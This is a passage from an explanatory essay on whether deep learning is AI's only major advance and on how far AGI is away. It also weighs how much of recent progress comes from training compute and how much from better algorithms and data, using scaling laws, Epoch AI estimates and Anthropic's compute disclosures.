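Kai-Fu Lee went further, claiming that deep learning was the only major advance in the field's 70-year history. In 2018 he told an audience not to expect "a renaissance age with a zillion discoveries", Quartz reported. In the Time Sensitive interview *Kai-Fu Lee on the Power of A.I. to Transform Humanity*, he also described deep learning as "a really big pattern-recognition engine". But he later named three big things at a Stanford seminar in December 2025, transcribed as *How the Rise of AI in China Can Benefit the World* (2025): deep learning, the transformer, and the wave of generative AI that ChatGPT began.

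### The backpropagation argument

The writer James Somers argued more fully that deep learning is the only major advance in *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (MIT Technology Review, 2017). He reasoned that AI had become deep learning, and that deep learning is backpropagation, which Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams had described in a 1986 paper. He concluded that the field was relying on an old discovery and might already have got nearly everything it could from it. Hinton complained in the article that most conference papers made only minor variations on existing work.

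Somers's premise has held up, because developers still train the leading models by backpropagation. But the plateau did not arrive, so the method's age was a poor guide to how much people could still do with it. Google researchers had published the transformer three months before the article came out, and the language models built on it can do far more than any system Somers described.

Backpropagation was also not enough by itself. To find the slope for a weight in an early layer, it multiplies together the slopes of all the layers above. The S-shaped function that researchers commonly used in the 1980s has a slope of at most ¼, so over ten layers (leaving aside the weights) the signal shrinks to at most

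$$\left(\tfrac14\right)^{10} \approx 0.000001$$

and the early layers hardly learn. The simpler rule in AlexNet, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has a slope of 1 for every positive number, so the signal gets through.

In *There's Only One Idea In AI*, Bram Cohen, the programmer who created BitTorrent, treats this remedy as part of the one idea. He thinks someone could have published it in 1995 and advanced the field by decades. If so, the 1986 paper left out something worth decades of progress, which is hard to reconcile with the view that deep learning is simply backpropagation. But "decades" is probably an overestimate, because a 1995 desktop computer, at perhaps 50 million operations a second, would have needed about 300 years to train AlexNet.

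### Three ways to count

The number of major advances depends on whether "major" means a new idea, a new range of abilities, or a large effect compared with doing without the advance. Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* lists four breakthroughs: deep networks, transformers, learning from human feedback, and reasoning models. It argues that the mechanisms behind all four existed by the 1990s, so they count as advances in ability but not as new ideas. On its account, each breakthrough used a new source of data: first labelled photographs, then the web, then human judgements, then programs that check answers.

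The first candidate for a major advance within deep learning is training many-layered networks on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do thousands of multiplications at once. Nvidia built them for games, and researchers at first had to use workarounds to run anything else on them. Then Nvidia released CUDA, a platform for general programming on its chips, and Krizhevsky used it to write AlexNet, according to IEEE Spectrum. Networks trained this way soon led in labelling photographs, recognising speech and translating text, and no other method of the time came close. The method would have spread without AlexNet, since a Swiss group had already won a traffic-sign contest with GPU-trained networks in 2011.

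In a *transformer*, each token $i$ produces three lists of numbers: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The network compares the token's query with every key, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

$$\text{output}_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{e^{\,q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}{\sum_m e^{\,q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt d}}$$

where $d$ is the length of the lists. Take the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". If "it" scores 2 against "trophy" and 0 against "suitcase", and the other words are ignored, "trophy" gets 88% of the weight. Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues had introduced attention in 2014 as an addition to translation networks that read one word at a time. The transformer dropped the word-by-word reading, so GPUs could process a whole passage at once during training, and this made today's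 language models practical.

Freethink doubts that the transformer was essential. It cites researchers who spent about a year adjusting a different design, a state-space model, until it matched BERT, an early transformer, on the same data. But those researchers had a known target. BERT was also small, and the transformer's advantage over older designs grows with scale.

*Self-play* lets a program generate its own training data by playing against itself. In DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017), a network suggested moves, a search improved on them, and the network then trained to match the search's choices and predict the winner. Within three days, without training on any human games, it could beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, and it won their match 100 games to nil. The idea goes back to Arthur Samuel's draughts program of the 1950s. It works best where there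 are fixed rules and a clear winner.

*Diffusion models* generate images by removing noise. During training, the developers mix a picture $x_0$ with random static $\varepsilon$,

$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\;x_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon$$

with $\alpha_t$ falling from nearly 1 to nearly 0, and the network learns to estimate the static. To make a new picture, it starts from pure static and removes a little at a time. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed the method in 2015, borrowing from the physics of gases, and by 2022 it could turn a written description into a convincing picture. Other methods can also generate pictures, including transformers that produce an image piece by piece.

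Learning from human feedback starts with people choosing the better of two outputs, A or B. A second network learns to give each output a score $r$ such that

$$P(\text{A preferred})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

and reinforcement learning then trains the model to produce outputs with high scores. Freethink dates this to OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022, but Paul Christiano and colleagues had used it in 2017 to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. It made chatbots follow instructions. OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

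Reinforcement learning for reasoning rewards a language model when its worked solution ends in a correct answer. Freethink traces the mathematics behind this method to 1992. OpenAI reported that o1, which was trained this way, solved 74% of the problems in a competition for strong American school students, compared with 12% for GPT-4o.

Several candidates come from outside deep learning. *Monte Carlo tree search*, which Rémi Coulom introduced in 2006, judges a move in a game by playing out many partly random continuations. A common version keeps choosing the move with the highest value of

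$$\frac{w}{n}+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

where the move has won $w$ of its $n$ trials so far, $N$ is the number of trials for all moves together, and $c$ is a constant. The first term favours moves that have done well and the second favours moves with few trials. With this method, Go programs rose from weak to strong amateurs in a few years.

*SAT solvers* look for true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of constraints. When a series of guesses leads to a contradiction, a modern solver identifies the guesses responsible and adds a rule against that combination. This technique dates from 1996. In 2016 Marijn Heule and colleagues used a solver to settle an old question about colouring whole numbers, with a proof that took up 200 terabytes.

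Researchers in causal inference have developed rules for deciding, from a diagram of what might cause what, whether ordinary records are enough to calculate the effect of an intervention. Judea Pearl published the main rules in 1995. Mathematicians proved in 2006 that they are complete, meaning that if the rules give no answer, no other method can find one from the same diagram and records. *Knowledge graphs* store facts as links between things, such as "Hamburg, is in, Germany". The idea dates from the 1960s, and Google and others have since applied it on a huge scale.

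| Candidate | New idea since 2006? | New range of abilities? | Large effect across AI, compared with the best substitute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep networks on GPUs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Transformer | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Self-play | No | Mainly games | Mainly games |
| Diffusion models | Yes | Yes | Probably modest |
| Human feedback | A new combination | Made existing abilities usable | Unclear |
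| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | No | Yes | Yes |
| Monte Carlo tree search | Yes | Mainly games | Mainly games |
| SAT solvers | No | Mostly before 2006 | Only for problems stated as constraints |
| Causal inference | No | Mostly for human researchers | Small so far |
| Knowledge graphs | No | No | Mainly search engines |

Some of these verdicts are debatable, but by this count three advances were new ideas, four brought a new range of abilities, and two had a large effect across the field. No criterion is met only by deep learning. AlexNet, the breakthrough of 2012, does not count as a new idea, so anyone who dismisses later work because its mathematics is old has to dismiss AlexNet too.

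Deep learning can still be counted as the only major advance if the term covers everything that involves training a many-layered network, since the transformer, diffusion and reasoning models are then all applications of it. The same rule would leave aviation with only one advance since 1903, because it would treat the jet engine as an application of the aeroplane.

In 2021, Kenneth Forbus, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, counted three revolutions under way in AI: deep learning, knowledge graphs and reasoning. *Evaluating revolutions in artificial intelligence from a human perspective*, his chapter for the OECD, defines a revolution as a radical improvement in abilities that people have widely adopted and that brings significant benefits. Google's knowledge graph held 70 billion facts. Amazon's engineers used a reasoning program to find faults in their designs that sometimes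 appeared only after a sequence of more than 30 events.

Forbus's examples show that parts of AI other than deep learning also made practical progress, but they are weaker evidence of progress toward general intelligence. Forbus rates machine reasoning as very high in depth but low in flexibility, because a person usually has to translate the problem into formal terms first. Language models have since begun to do some of that translation.

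### Systems that combine learning with search

When Lee argued in 2018 that the headlines about Go were about a mere application of deep learning, he left out half of how AlphaGo worked. Its neural networks suggested promising moves and estimated who was winning, and a Monte Carlo tree search used their judgements to look ahead. DeepMind later measured what the search contributed to AlphaGo Zero. The full program had a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale, and its network without any search had 3,055. A player who is $D$ points weaker should win a share of about

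$$\frac{1}{1+10^{D/400}}$$

of the games, which for a gap of 2,130 points is roughly one in 200,000. Search without deep networks had reached only strong amateur level, so the program needed both.

DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) combined a language model with a symbolic program that derives every consequence it can from the facts about a figure. Suppose the task is to prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles. The symbolic program may get stuck because no rule applies to the figure as drawn. The language model then adds a point, such as the midpoint of the third side. Joining this point to the opposite corner gives two triangles with matching sides, and the symbolic program can finish the proof. On 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the symbolic program solved 14 alone, 18 with human-written rules for adding points, and 25 with the language model.

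### Marcus's case for a new paradigm

Gary Marcus cites AlphaGeometry as an example of the direction AI should take. He has not proposed abandoning deep learning. *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018) set out ten concerns about the method and concluded that it must be supplemented by other techniques to reach AGI. An essay in Nautilus also looked for another idea to combine with deep learning. *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* (Marcus, 2024) still argued that the field needed a paradigm shift, and named *neurosymbolic* systems, which join neural networks to explicit symbols and rules, as a promising alternative.

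Marcus published an experiment in the 1990s that shows what he thinks symbols add. He trained a small network to copy binary numbers, using only even ones, which end in 0. When given an odd number, the network copied the other digits but still ended with 0, because the unit for the last digit had only been trained to output 0. A person infers the rule that the output equals the input and applies it to any input. A one-line program can apply the same rule because it contains a variable that can stand for any number.

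Hybrids can also be cheap. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026) describes a solver for ARC puzzles that has no neural network. It searches for short programs that reproduce the examples, and it scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 per puzzle. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 competition with 24%, it reached 31.53%. But the winner of the 2026 competition scored 91.25%, so this hybrid is better evidence that symbolic methods save money than that they are necessary for high scores.

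The same has happened in mathematics. In July 2025, a year and a half after AlphaGeometry, a version of Google's Gemini reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by writing its proofs in ordinary language, with no hand-built geometry program. Marcus can fairly reply that today's models often write and run code or send their proofs to a checker, and that code and proof checkers are symbolic. Some of what he asked for has therefore arrived, but the models learned to use these tools through training. The remaining disagreement is about whether engineers have to build the symbolic part into the system or whether a network can acquire it by gradient descent, and the recent results favour the second view.

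### From one advance to a distant AGI

Lee told Project Syndicate that reaching AGI would take several advances at least as large as deep learning, and in 2018 he had put it decades away, according to TIME. He seems to reason that if major advances come about once every 20 years and AGI needs several more, it must be very far off.

Even if the count of one is right, it says little about the rate. Suppose major advances arrive at random. Seeing exactly one in 20 years is statistically compatible, at the usual 95% level, with an average gap of anything from about 3.6 to 790 years. And if the average really is 20 years, the chance of at least one more within $t$ years is

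$$1-e^{-t/20}$$

or 22% over five years and 39% over ten. Someone who thinks progress depends on rare, unpredictable breakthroughs should therefore be less sure that the next one is far away.

The economist Robin Hanson argued in AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that if AI arrived in a single leap with an average wait of 200 years, it would have about a one in 200 chance of coming next year. Hanson expected human-level AI to take at least a century, but for the opposite reason to Lee's. He thought that innovation consists mostly of small steps, as when locomotives improved fairly smoothly from 1800, and that even big ideas need many small ones to make them work. He regarded AlphaGo as an unusually large step, though no larger than others in the history of computing. In his view, the important question is how much work remains, which can't be measured by counting breakthroughs.

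Expert estimates of how many breakthroughs are missing have also changed. In 2018 Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said AI needed perhaps another half a dozen or a dozen breakthroughs like deep learning (Mind Matters' *Deep Learning won't solve AI* (2018)). In a later interview with CMSWire, he said it would probably take one or two more big innovations, with today's large models as a key component, though he was less sure whether they were the only one. This is the impression of one expert whose company builds such models, but it shows how the estimated number can fall without another discovery on the scale of deep learning.

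The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that needing a new paradigm would not make AGI distant, because the important question is how much of the present one it would replace. He compares AI methods to an evolutionary tree. A successor that kept the transformer and changed only the training would branch off recently, and recent landmarks on his list arrived quickly: chatbots in 2022, five years after the previous landmark, and reasoning models two years later. A successor that abandoned neural networks would branch off in the 1950s. The researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that even this might not take long, since a new paradigm could go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence with at most about 30 person-years of research. Byrnes admits that this belief is unusual, and language models developed very differently.

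### The missing abilities

A better argument that AGI is distant is based on what current systems lack, not on the number of major advances. Most lists of what is missing include continual learning (acquiring knowledge after training ends), data efficiency and planning. People learn both Go and chess from far fewer games than machines do. Forbus estimates that a person would have to live for about 6,800 years to see as many games of Go as AlphaGo did. Planning means breaking a large goal into smaller ones, each with its own steps, and revising the plan when something goes wrong. Forbus adds that people still decide what AI systems should learn and gather the data for them. He expects a fourth AI revolution to produce systems that manage their own learning.

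Defenders of deep learning often answer that engineers who have built nine of a machine's ten components have made progress, even though the tenth is missing. The analogy is reasonable, but it assumes that someone knows how many components general AI needs. The last component may be the hardest, or turn out to be several.

It also matters how the components combine. Let $a_1,\dots,a_{10}$ be a system's scores on ten abilities, each between 0 and 1. General intelligence could be their average or their product:

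$$\frac{a_1+a_2+\dots+a_{10}}{10}\qquad\text{or}\qquad a_1\times a_2\times\dots\times a_{10}$$

The AGI definition by Hendrycks and colleagues averages a model's scores on ten abilities, and that average more than doubled between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The product of the scores was zero for both models, because neither could store new long-term memories. It would stay at zero however much the other nine scores improved, then jump once a model could store such memories. So someone who thinks general intelligence requires every ability at once can consistently say that AI was no more general in 2025 than in 2023, but can't infer from this that AGI is far away.

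AI has also gained some of its missing abilities without a new paradigm. The computer scientist Ernest Davis said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis* (2019) that AI lacked common sense, a way to represent meaning and a good theory of learning. He thought supplying them would take a major change of direction and then decades of work, and he did not expect human-level AI within 50 years. Asked what would impress him, he suggested a program that could read a simple story, or watch a film, and answer questions about it. Language models now routinely answer questions about stories, and some can do so for video. Their developers achieved this by continuing in the direction Davis thought was wrong, although they still have no good theory of why it worked.

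Planning may be following the same path, since GPT-6 Astra worked out how to win unfamiliar games, though the AI system that ran a shop at a loss shows how far planning over months has to go. Continual learning looks different, because a model whose weights no longer change cannot be trained on its own work, however large it is. Common sense could improve as models grew because the text they were trained on was full of it. Developers currently work around the limit on continual learning with written notes and long inputs. If notes prove to be enough, continual learning will need only better engineering; otherwise, it is the strongest candidate for an ability that requires a new idea.

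## How much of the progress comes from more computing power

Language models gained some of their missing abilities while developers made them larger, but developers also changed the methods and the data during that time. Researchers have tried to separate these causes to find how much of the improvement came from computing power, and their answers depend heavily on which years they study and what they compare today's methods with.

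### How fast training compute has grown

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model:

$$C = \text{chips} \times \text{top speed of each chip} \times \text{share of that speed achieved} \times \text{time}$$

Rough figures for AlexNet and for the largest of Meta's Llama 3.1 models show how much each part has changed:

| | AlexNet (2012) | Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | Increase |
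|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2 | 16,000 | 8,000 times |
| Top speed of each (operations per second) | 1.6 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 10<sup>15</sup> | 600 times |
| Time | 5 or 6 days | about 10 weeks | 13 times |
| Training compute | 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 80 million times |

The increase of 80 million times in just under twelve years works out at 4.7 times a year. That is typical of leading models. Epoch AI's researchers found in 2024 that the training compute of such models was growing 4 to 5 times a year. The largest part of the increase came from buying more chips. The chips also became faster, partly because they now work with less precise numbers, which neural networks tolerate well. More chips, faster chips and longer training together account for a factor of about 62 million, and the rest came from keeping the chips busier.

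These figures obscure some engineering advances. Spreading one calculation over thousands of chips leaves many of them waiting for data, and the problem gets worse as chips get faster and more numerous. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay on an online forum, points out that engineers have to keep inventing new techniques just to keep the chips running at the same share of their top speed. If they succeed, an outsider sees a company training bigger models at the same efficiency and attributes the growth entirely to more computing power.

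The final training run also uses only part of the available hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI chips now have the computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, the chip used to train Llama 3.1. Working together at the same efficiency, they could repeat that ten-week run in about 80 minutes. OpenAI accounted for perhaps 10% to 15% of the world's supply at the end of 2025, and it used that share for research and serving customers as well as training.

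### What extra compute buys

Developers were willing to spend so much because the results were predictable. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's pretraining loss falls along a smooth curve as its size, data and compute increase. Such a curve is called a *scaling law*. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known version in 2022:

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

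Here $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. The first term is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never perfectly predictable. The second falls as the model grows, and the third falls as the amount of training data grows. Training takes about $6ND$ operations.

DeepMind's model Gopher had 280 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99. The data term accounts for 0.25 of the 0.30 in avoidable loss, so Gopher was too big for its data. Hoffmann's team then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens. It used slightly more compute, and its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 = 1.94. By the same formula, a run that divided its compute optimally between weights and data could have matched Gopher with about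 a quarter of the operations.

Kaplan's earlier law gave the wrong division of compute between model size and training data. Given a hundred times more compute, it implied a model 29 times larger and only 3.5 times more data, whereas Hoffmann's team recommended roughly ten times more of each. The correction required no extra money or hardware, so it counts as an improvement in method.

Scaling laws also show how much compute it takes to make progress by scale alone. When compute is divided in the best way between model size and training data, the avoidable loss falls in proportion to $C^{-0.154}$, where $C$ is compute. Ten times more compute removes about 30% of the avoidable loss. Halving it takes 90 times more, which is three years of growth at 4.5 times a year. Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but not what the model will be able to do at that loss.

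### Measuring progress in methods

*Algorithmic progress* means that better methods or better data reduce, over time, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If a new method reaches that level with a third of the compute, each operation achieves as much as three did before, so effective compute triples without new chips.

One way to measure the gain is to track how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls. A 2026 review by Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. The two used about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b scored far higher on a broad exam-style test, which implies a gain of 2 to 5 times a year. But the method can give absurd results when there are few models to compare. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. A fivefold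 gain every month would multiply to 5<sup>12</sup>, or about 244 million, in a year.

The other way is to fit a statistical model to many AI systems at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale of ability, using their scores on 38 tests. They assumed that a model's ability $A$ depends on its compute $C$ as

$$A = k\,\ln C + b$$

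where $k$ is the benefit of extra compute and $b$ is the quality of the methods and data. To estimate $k$, they looked within three generations of Meta's Llama models. Each generation came in several sizes trained by the same recipe, so differences in ability within it should come from compute. This gave an average $k$ of 0.168. They then found that $b$ had risen by 0.297 a year among leading models. The compute needed for a fixed ability therefore fell each year by a factor of

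$$e^{\,0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

The estimate of $k$ is the weak point. Two Llama generations showed annual gains of 4 and 5 times, while the third showed 20 times, and the researchers could not explain why. Their full range of estimates runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

An earlier paper by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated the gain at about 3 times a year for language models between 2012 and 2023. Parker Whitfill later criticised its assumption that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. Companies that buy the most compute often have the best methods too, so a statistical analysis can wrongly attribute the effects of one to the other. Whitfill estimated that the true rate could be as little as a ninth of the published one. The Epoch AI review, whose author worked on both of the Ho papers, calls this objection potentially "devastating".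 Its best guess for all stages of training is still about 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50, though the author says this guess could easily change.

These rates imply a division of credit. If compute grows by a factor $c$ each year and methods and data improve by a factor $a$, then, because the two multiply, the share due to methods and data is

$$\frac{\ln a}{\ln a + \ln c}$$

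With compute growing 4.5 times a year, the estimates come out as follows:

| Estimate | Annual gain from methods and data | Their share of the growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| The 2024 paper (pretraining, 2012–2023) | 3 times | 42% |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6 times (range 1 to 50) | 54% (0% to 72%) |
| Epoch AI's 2026 best guess (all training) | 10 times (range 2 to 50) | 60% (32% to 72%) |

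So computing power probably supplied between a third and two thirds of the growth, although the ranges allow for more. That is a large share, but it doesn't fit the claim that deep learning has only been scaled up since 2012. Another forum essay, *My picture of the present in AI*, attributes perhaps 60% or 80% of current progress to something other than larger training runs and more spending on data.

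### An advantage that grows with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments to find the new ideas behind this progress. They found surprisingly few that mattered, even though a gain of several times a year suggests a steady stream of them.

The researchers began with a small transformer of 3.6 million weights and replaced its modern parts with older ones, one at a time. They found that a newer rule for each unit's output had cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, and a better way of marking the order of the tokens had cut it by 1.44. Moving a step that keeps the numbers in a stable range had cut it by 1.87. Newer schedules for the size of the training steps made less than 5% difference. The savings overlapped. Reverting four improvements together reduced efficiency by a factor of 1.33, compared with the 3.43 predicted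 from the separate results. The benefit of these four improvements did not grow noticeably as the models got larger.

By contrast, the 2017 change of design was *scale-dependent*, meaning that its benefit grows with the amount of compute. The transformer replaced the *LSTM* (long short-term memory network), which reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. Gundlach's team trained both designs in a range of sizes on the same web text. An LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute to match a modern transformer trained with 10<sup>15</sup> operations, and 26 times as much to match one trained with 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>.

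The researchers fitted a curve to the loss of each design, taking 1.9 as the part that no model can remove:

$$L_{\text{transformer}} - 1.9 = 86.2\;C^{-0.093} \qquad\qquad L_{\text{LSTM}} - 1.9 = 39.7\;C^{-0.067}$$

The transformer's loss falls faster because its exponent is larger. Setting the two losses equal gives the number of times more compute that an LSTM needs to match a transformer trained with $C$ operations:

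$$\text{gain} \approx 10^{-5.03}\; C^{\,0.39}$$

The gain comes to about 6 at a compute of 10<sup>15</sup> and 23 at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>, close to the reported gaps. It grows by a factor of about 2.4 with every tenfold increase in compute, reaching about 8,000 at 10<sup>23</sup>.

Gundlach's team took 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations as the size of a leading training run in 2025, based on a trend for notable models that lies well below the largest runs. At that size, the gain is about 10,000-fold. They doubled it to allow for *mixture-of-experts* designs, which use only part of the network for each token, for a total of 21,400. Of this, a factor of 846 came from replacing the LSTM with the transformer and nearly 10 from correcting the balance between model size and data. On a logarithmic scale, used because the gains multiply, these two changes accounted for 91% of the total. Both gains depend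 on scale, so most of the measured progress after 2017 would have come from using two ideas at ever larger sizes.

The extrapolation is fragile. The experiments took three days on eight graphics processors, and all the LSTM runs stopped below 10<sup>17</sup> operations, according to Epoch AI's review. The gap of 26 implies an LSTM run of about 8 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations, so even that figure seems to rely on extending the fitted curve beyond the data. Reaching 10<sup>23</sup> operations means extending the curve by a further factor of more than 100,000.

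The total gain then depends heavily on the small difference between the exponents, 0.093 and 0.067. Gundlach and colleagues tested this on their total for 2012 to 2023, which they first put at 6,930 and later revised to 3,360. When they made the difference a quarter larger or smaller but kept the curves fixed at 10<sup>16</sup> operations, where they had measurements, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed the exponent and left the rest of the formula alone, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain, so this finding is more robust than the total.

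The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM, because researchers have spent years finding the best settings for large transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs. Switching off *dropout*, a standard technique that randomly disables units during training, cut the loss of one of Gundlach's LSTMs from 6.5 to 5.9. Other settings might narrow the gap further or change how it grows.

If the gain does grow with scale, the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the algorithm used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that trains the same mixture-of-experts transformer every year with more compute. Its efficiency rises by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer. Both figures are correct, even though the company has invented nothing new.

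In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) thinks this distorts companies' own figures much less, because they probably measure progress every few months. Compute grows only moderately in that time, and so does the advantage of the ideas they already have. The warning applies most to comparisons across a decade, such as the 2024 estimate of 3 times a year.

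### Better data

The 2024 estimate implied a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues' revised total is less than a sixth of that, but they ran no experiments on data, which may explain much of the difference.

Epoch AI's review compares GPT-2, from 2019, with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later. If efficiency improved 10 times a year, the later model's methods should be about a million times more efficient. Yet both models are transformers, and the differences in design seem far too small to explain that gain. The review therefore follows the researcher Beren Millidge in attributing most of it to data. GPT-2 learned from web pages with little filtering. Developers now select and rewrite text, have models generate more of it and tailor it to the tasks they care about. They also buy data, and one supplier, Surge AI, reportedly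 had revenue of more than $1 billion.

The forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* gives an example that involves no machine-written text. Gopher matched two families of 2023 models on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, with roughly a tenth of their compute, even though it was older and had the wrong balance of model size and training data. The description of Gopher's methods doesn't obviously explain this, so its training text is a likely cause.

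Some gains attributed to data partly reflect how compute is counted. In *distillation*, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance for about 3% of its training compute, but the usual figures leave out the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation reduces the compute needed for an existing ability and does little to explain how the best models improve. Some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress, which the review acknowledges is another difficulty for the data explanation.

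Chollet's complaint about training on practice versions of the ARC puzzles applies here too. Critics can fairly say that some of the progress credited to algorithms comes from better-suited training examples.

### Anthropic's figures

The estimates so far rely on public information because the leading companies usually keep their training compute secret. Anthropic made an exception when it disclosed that most Claude models of 2026 used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training. The disclosure covers some models that were the most capable available, and outsiders had generally overestimated the compute used. Kaplan, now at Anthropic, wrote that algorithmic progress had driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. His fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish said that compute tracks the advance of the best models less closely than people expect, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*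 (2026).

Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train GPT-4, which was released in March 2023. If the largest training runs had kept growing 4.5 times a year, they would have reached about 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations by the autumn of 2026. A Claude model trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations used at most a fortieth of that. It can do far more than GPT-4, though its training took less than five times as many operations.

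The word "most" leaves room for exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, the forum writer Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations without contradicting the statement. Nesov also guesses that one of the smaller models learned partly from Mythos. If so, that model's total would leave out some of the compute used to create it. Early in 2025, Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10<sup>26</sup> model but that later models would be much bigger, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

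Kaplan's statement may not conflict with Gundlach's finding that most progress came from scaling up two ideas, because they cover different periods and kinds of training. Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments on pretraining, measured progress from the LSTM, and compared their results with other estimates only up to 2023. Kaplan is describing the last few years at one company, whose models also go through reinforcement learning. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the first reasoning models improved as much as they would have with ten times more pretraining compute, but they leave this gain out of their total.

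The two findings together suggest that the source of progress has changed. Claude models improved a great deal with only moderately more compute. If progress still came mainly from the transformer's growing advantage, they would have improved only moderately, so better data, reinforcement learning or methods that Anthropic hasn't published must have contributed. Epoch AI had already noted in its review that capabilities rose over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the more likely reason. Anthropic hasn't published a breakdown, and its statement doesn't specify how much of what it calls algorithmic progress comes from better data. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he has no access to their figures, so its experience may not be typical.

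Algorithmic progress needs computing power too. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers have to test their ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) distinguishes two needs. Some innovations require many operations in total, for instance because researchers must train large models to test them. Others, such as better ways of dividing work among chips, require few operations but many chips at once.

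Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for this dependence:

$$\text{software progress} \;\propto\; \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{research compute}^{0.45}$$

In this formula, doubling only the compute for experiments raises the rate of progress by 37%, and doubling only the labour raises it by 46%. The exponents are rough assumptions. But if the formula is even approximately right, when a company uses its new chips for experiments instead of a bigger final training run, its progress will seem to come from better algorithms even though much of it still comes from computing power.

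### Whether bought progress is insight

Sceptics argue that progress bought with more compute reflects companies' wealth rather than a better understanding of intelligence. Gundlach's curves allow a rough test of this, because they estimate how much compute the older LSTM design would need to match a transformer. To match a modern transformer trained with 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, an LSTM would need about 2 × 10<sup>27</sup>. With compute growing 4.5 times a year, buying more chips for the older design would still have produced progress, but it would have reached this level about six years later.

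The curves also show why nobody can divide the credit cleanly between compute and design. Each one's share depends on which change comes first. Suppose a developer starts with an LSTM and 10<sup>15</sup> operations and ends with a transformer and 10<sup>23</sup>. If the extra compute comes first, it multiplies effective compute by 100 million, and switching to the transformer then multiplies it by about 8,000, which is a third of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. If the switch comes first, it multiplies effective compute by only 6, which is about 7% of the same total gain, and the extra compute accounts for the rest.

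Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks sceptics misunderstand how compute relates to insight. In his short 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", he argued that general methods that use computation have always proved the most effective in the end, by a large margin. Researchers in chess, Go, speech and vision kept building their knowledge of the subject into their systems. This helped at first but later held them back, and simpler systems based on search or learning overtook theirs as computers became cheaper. The lesson is bitter because the researchers' own knowledge mattered so little. On this view, the real discovery is a method that keeps improving with more compute.

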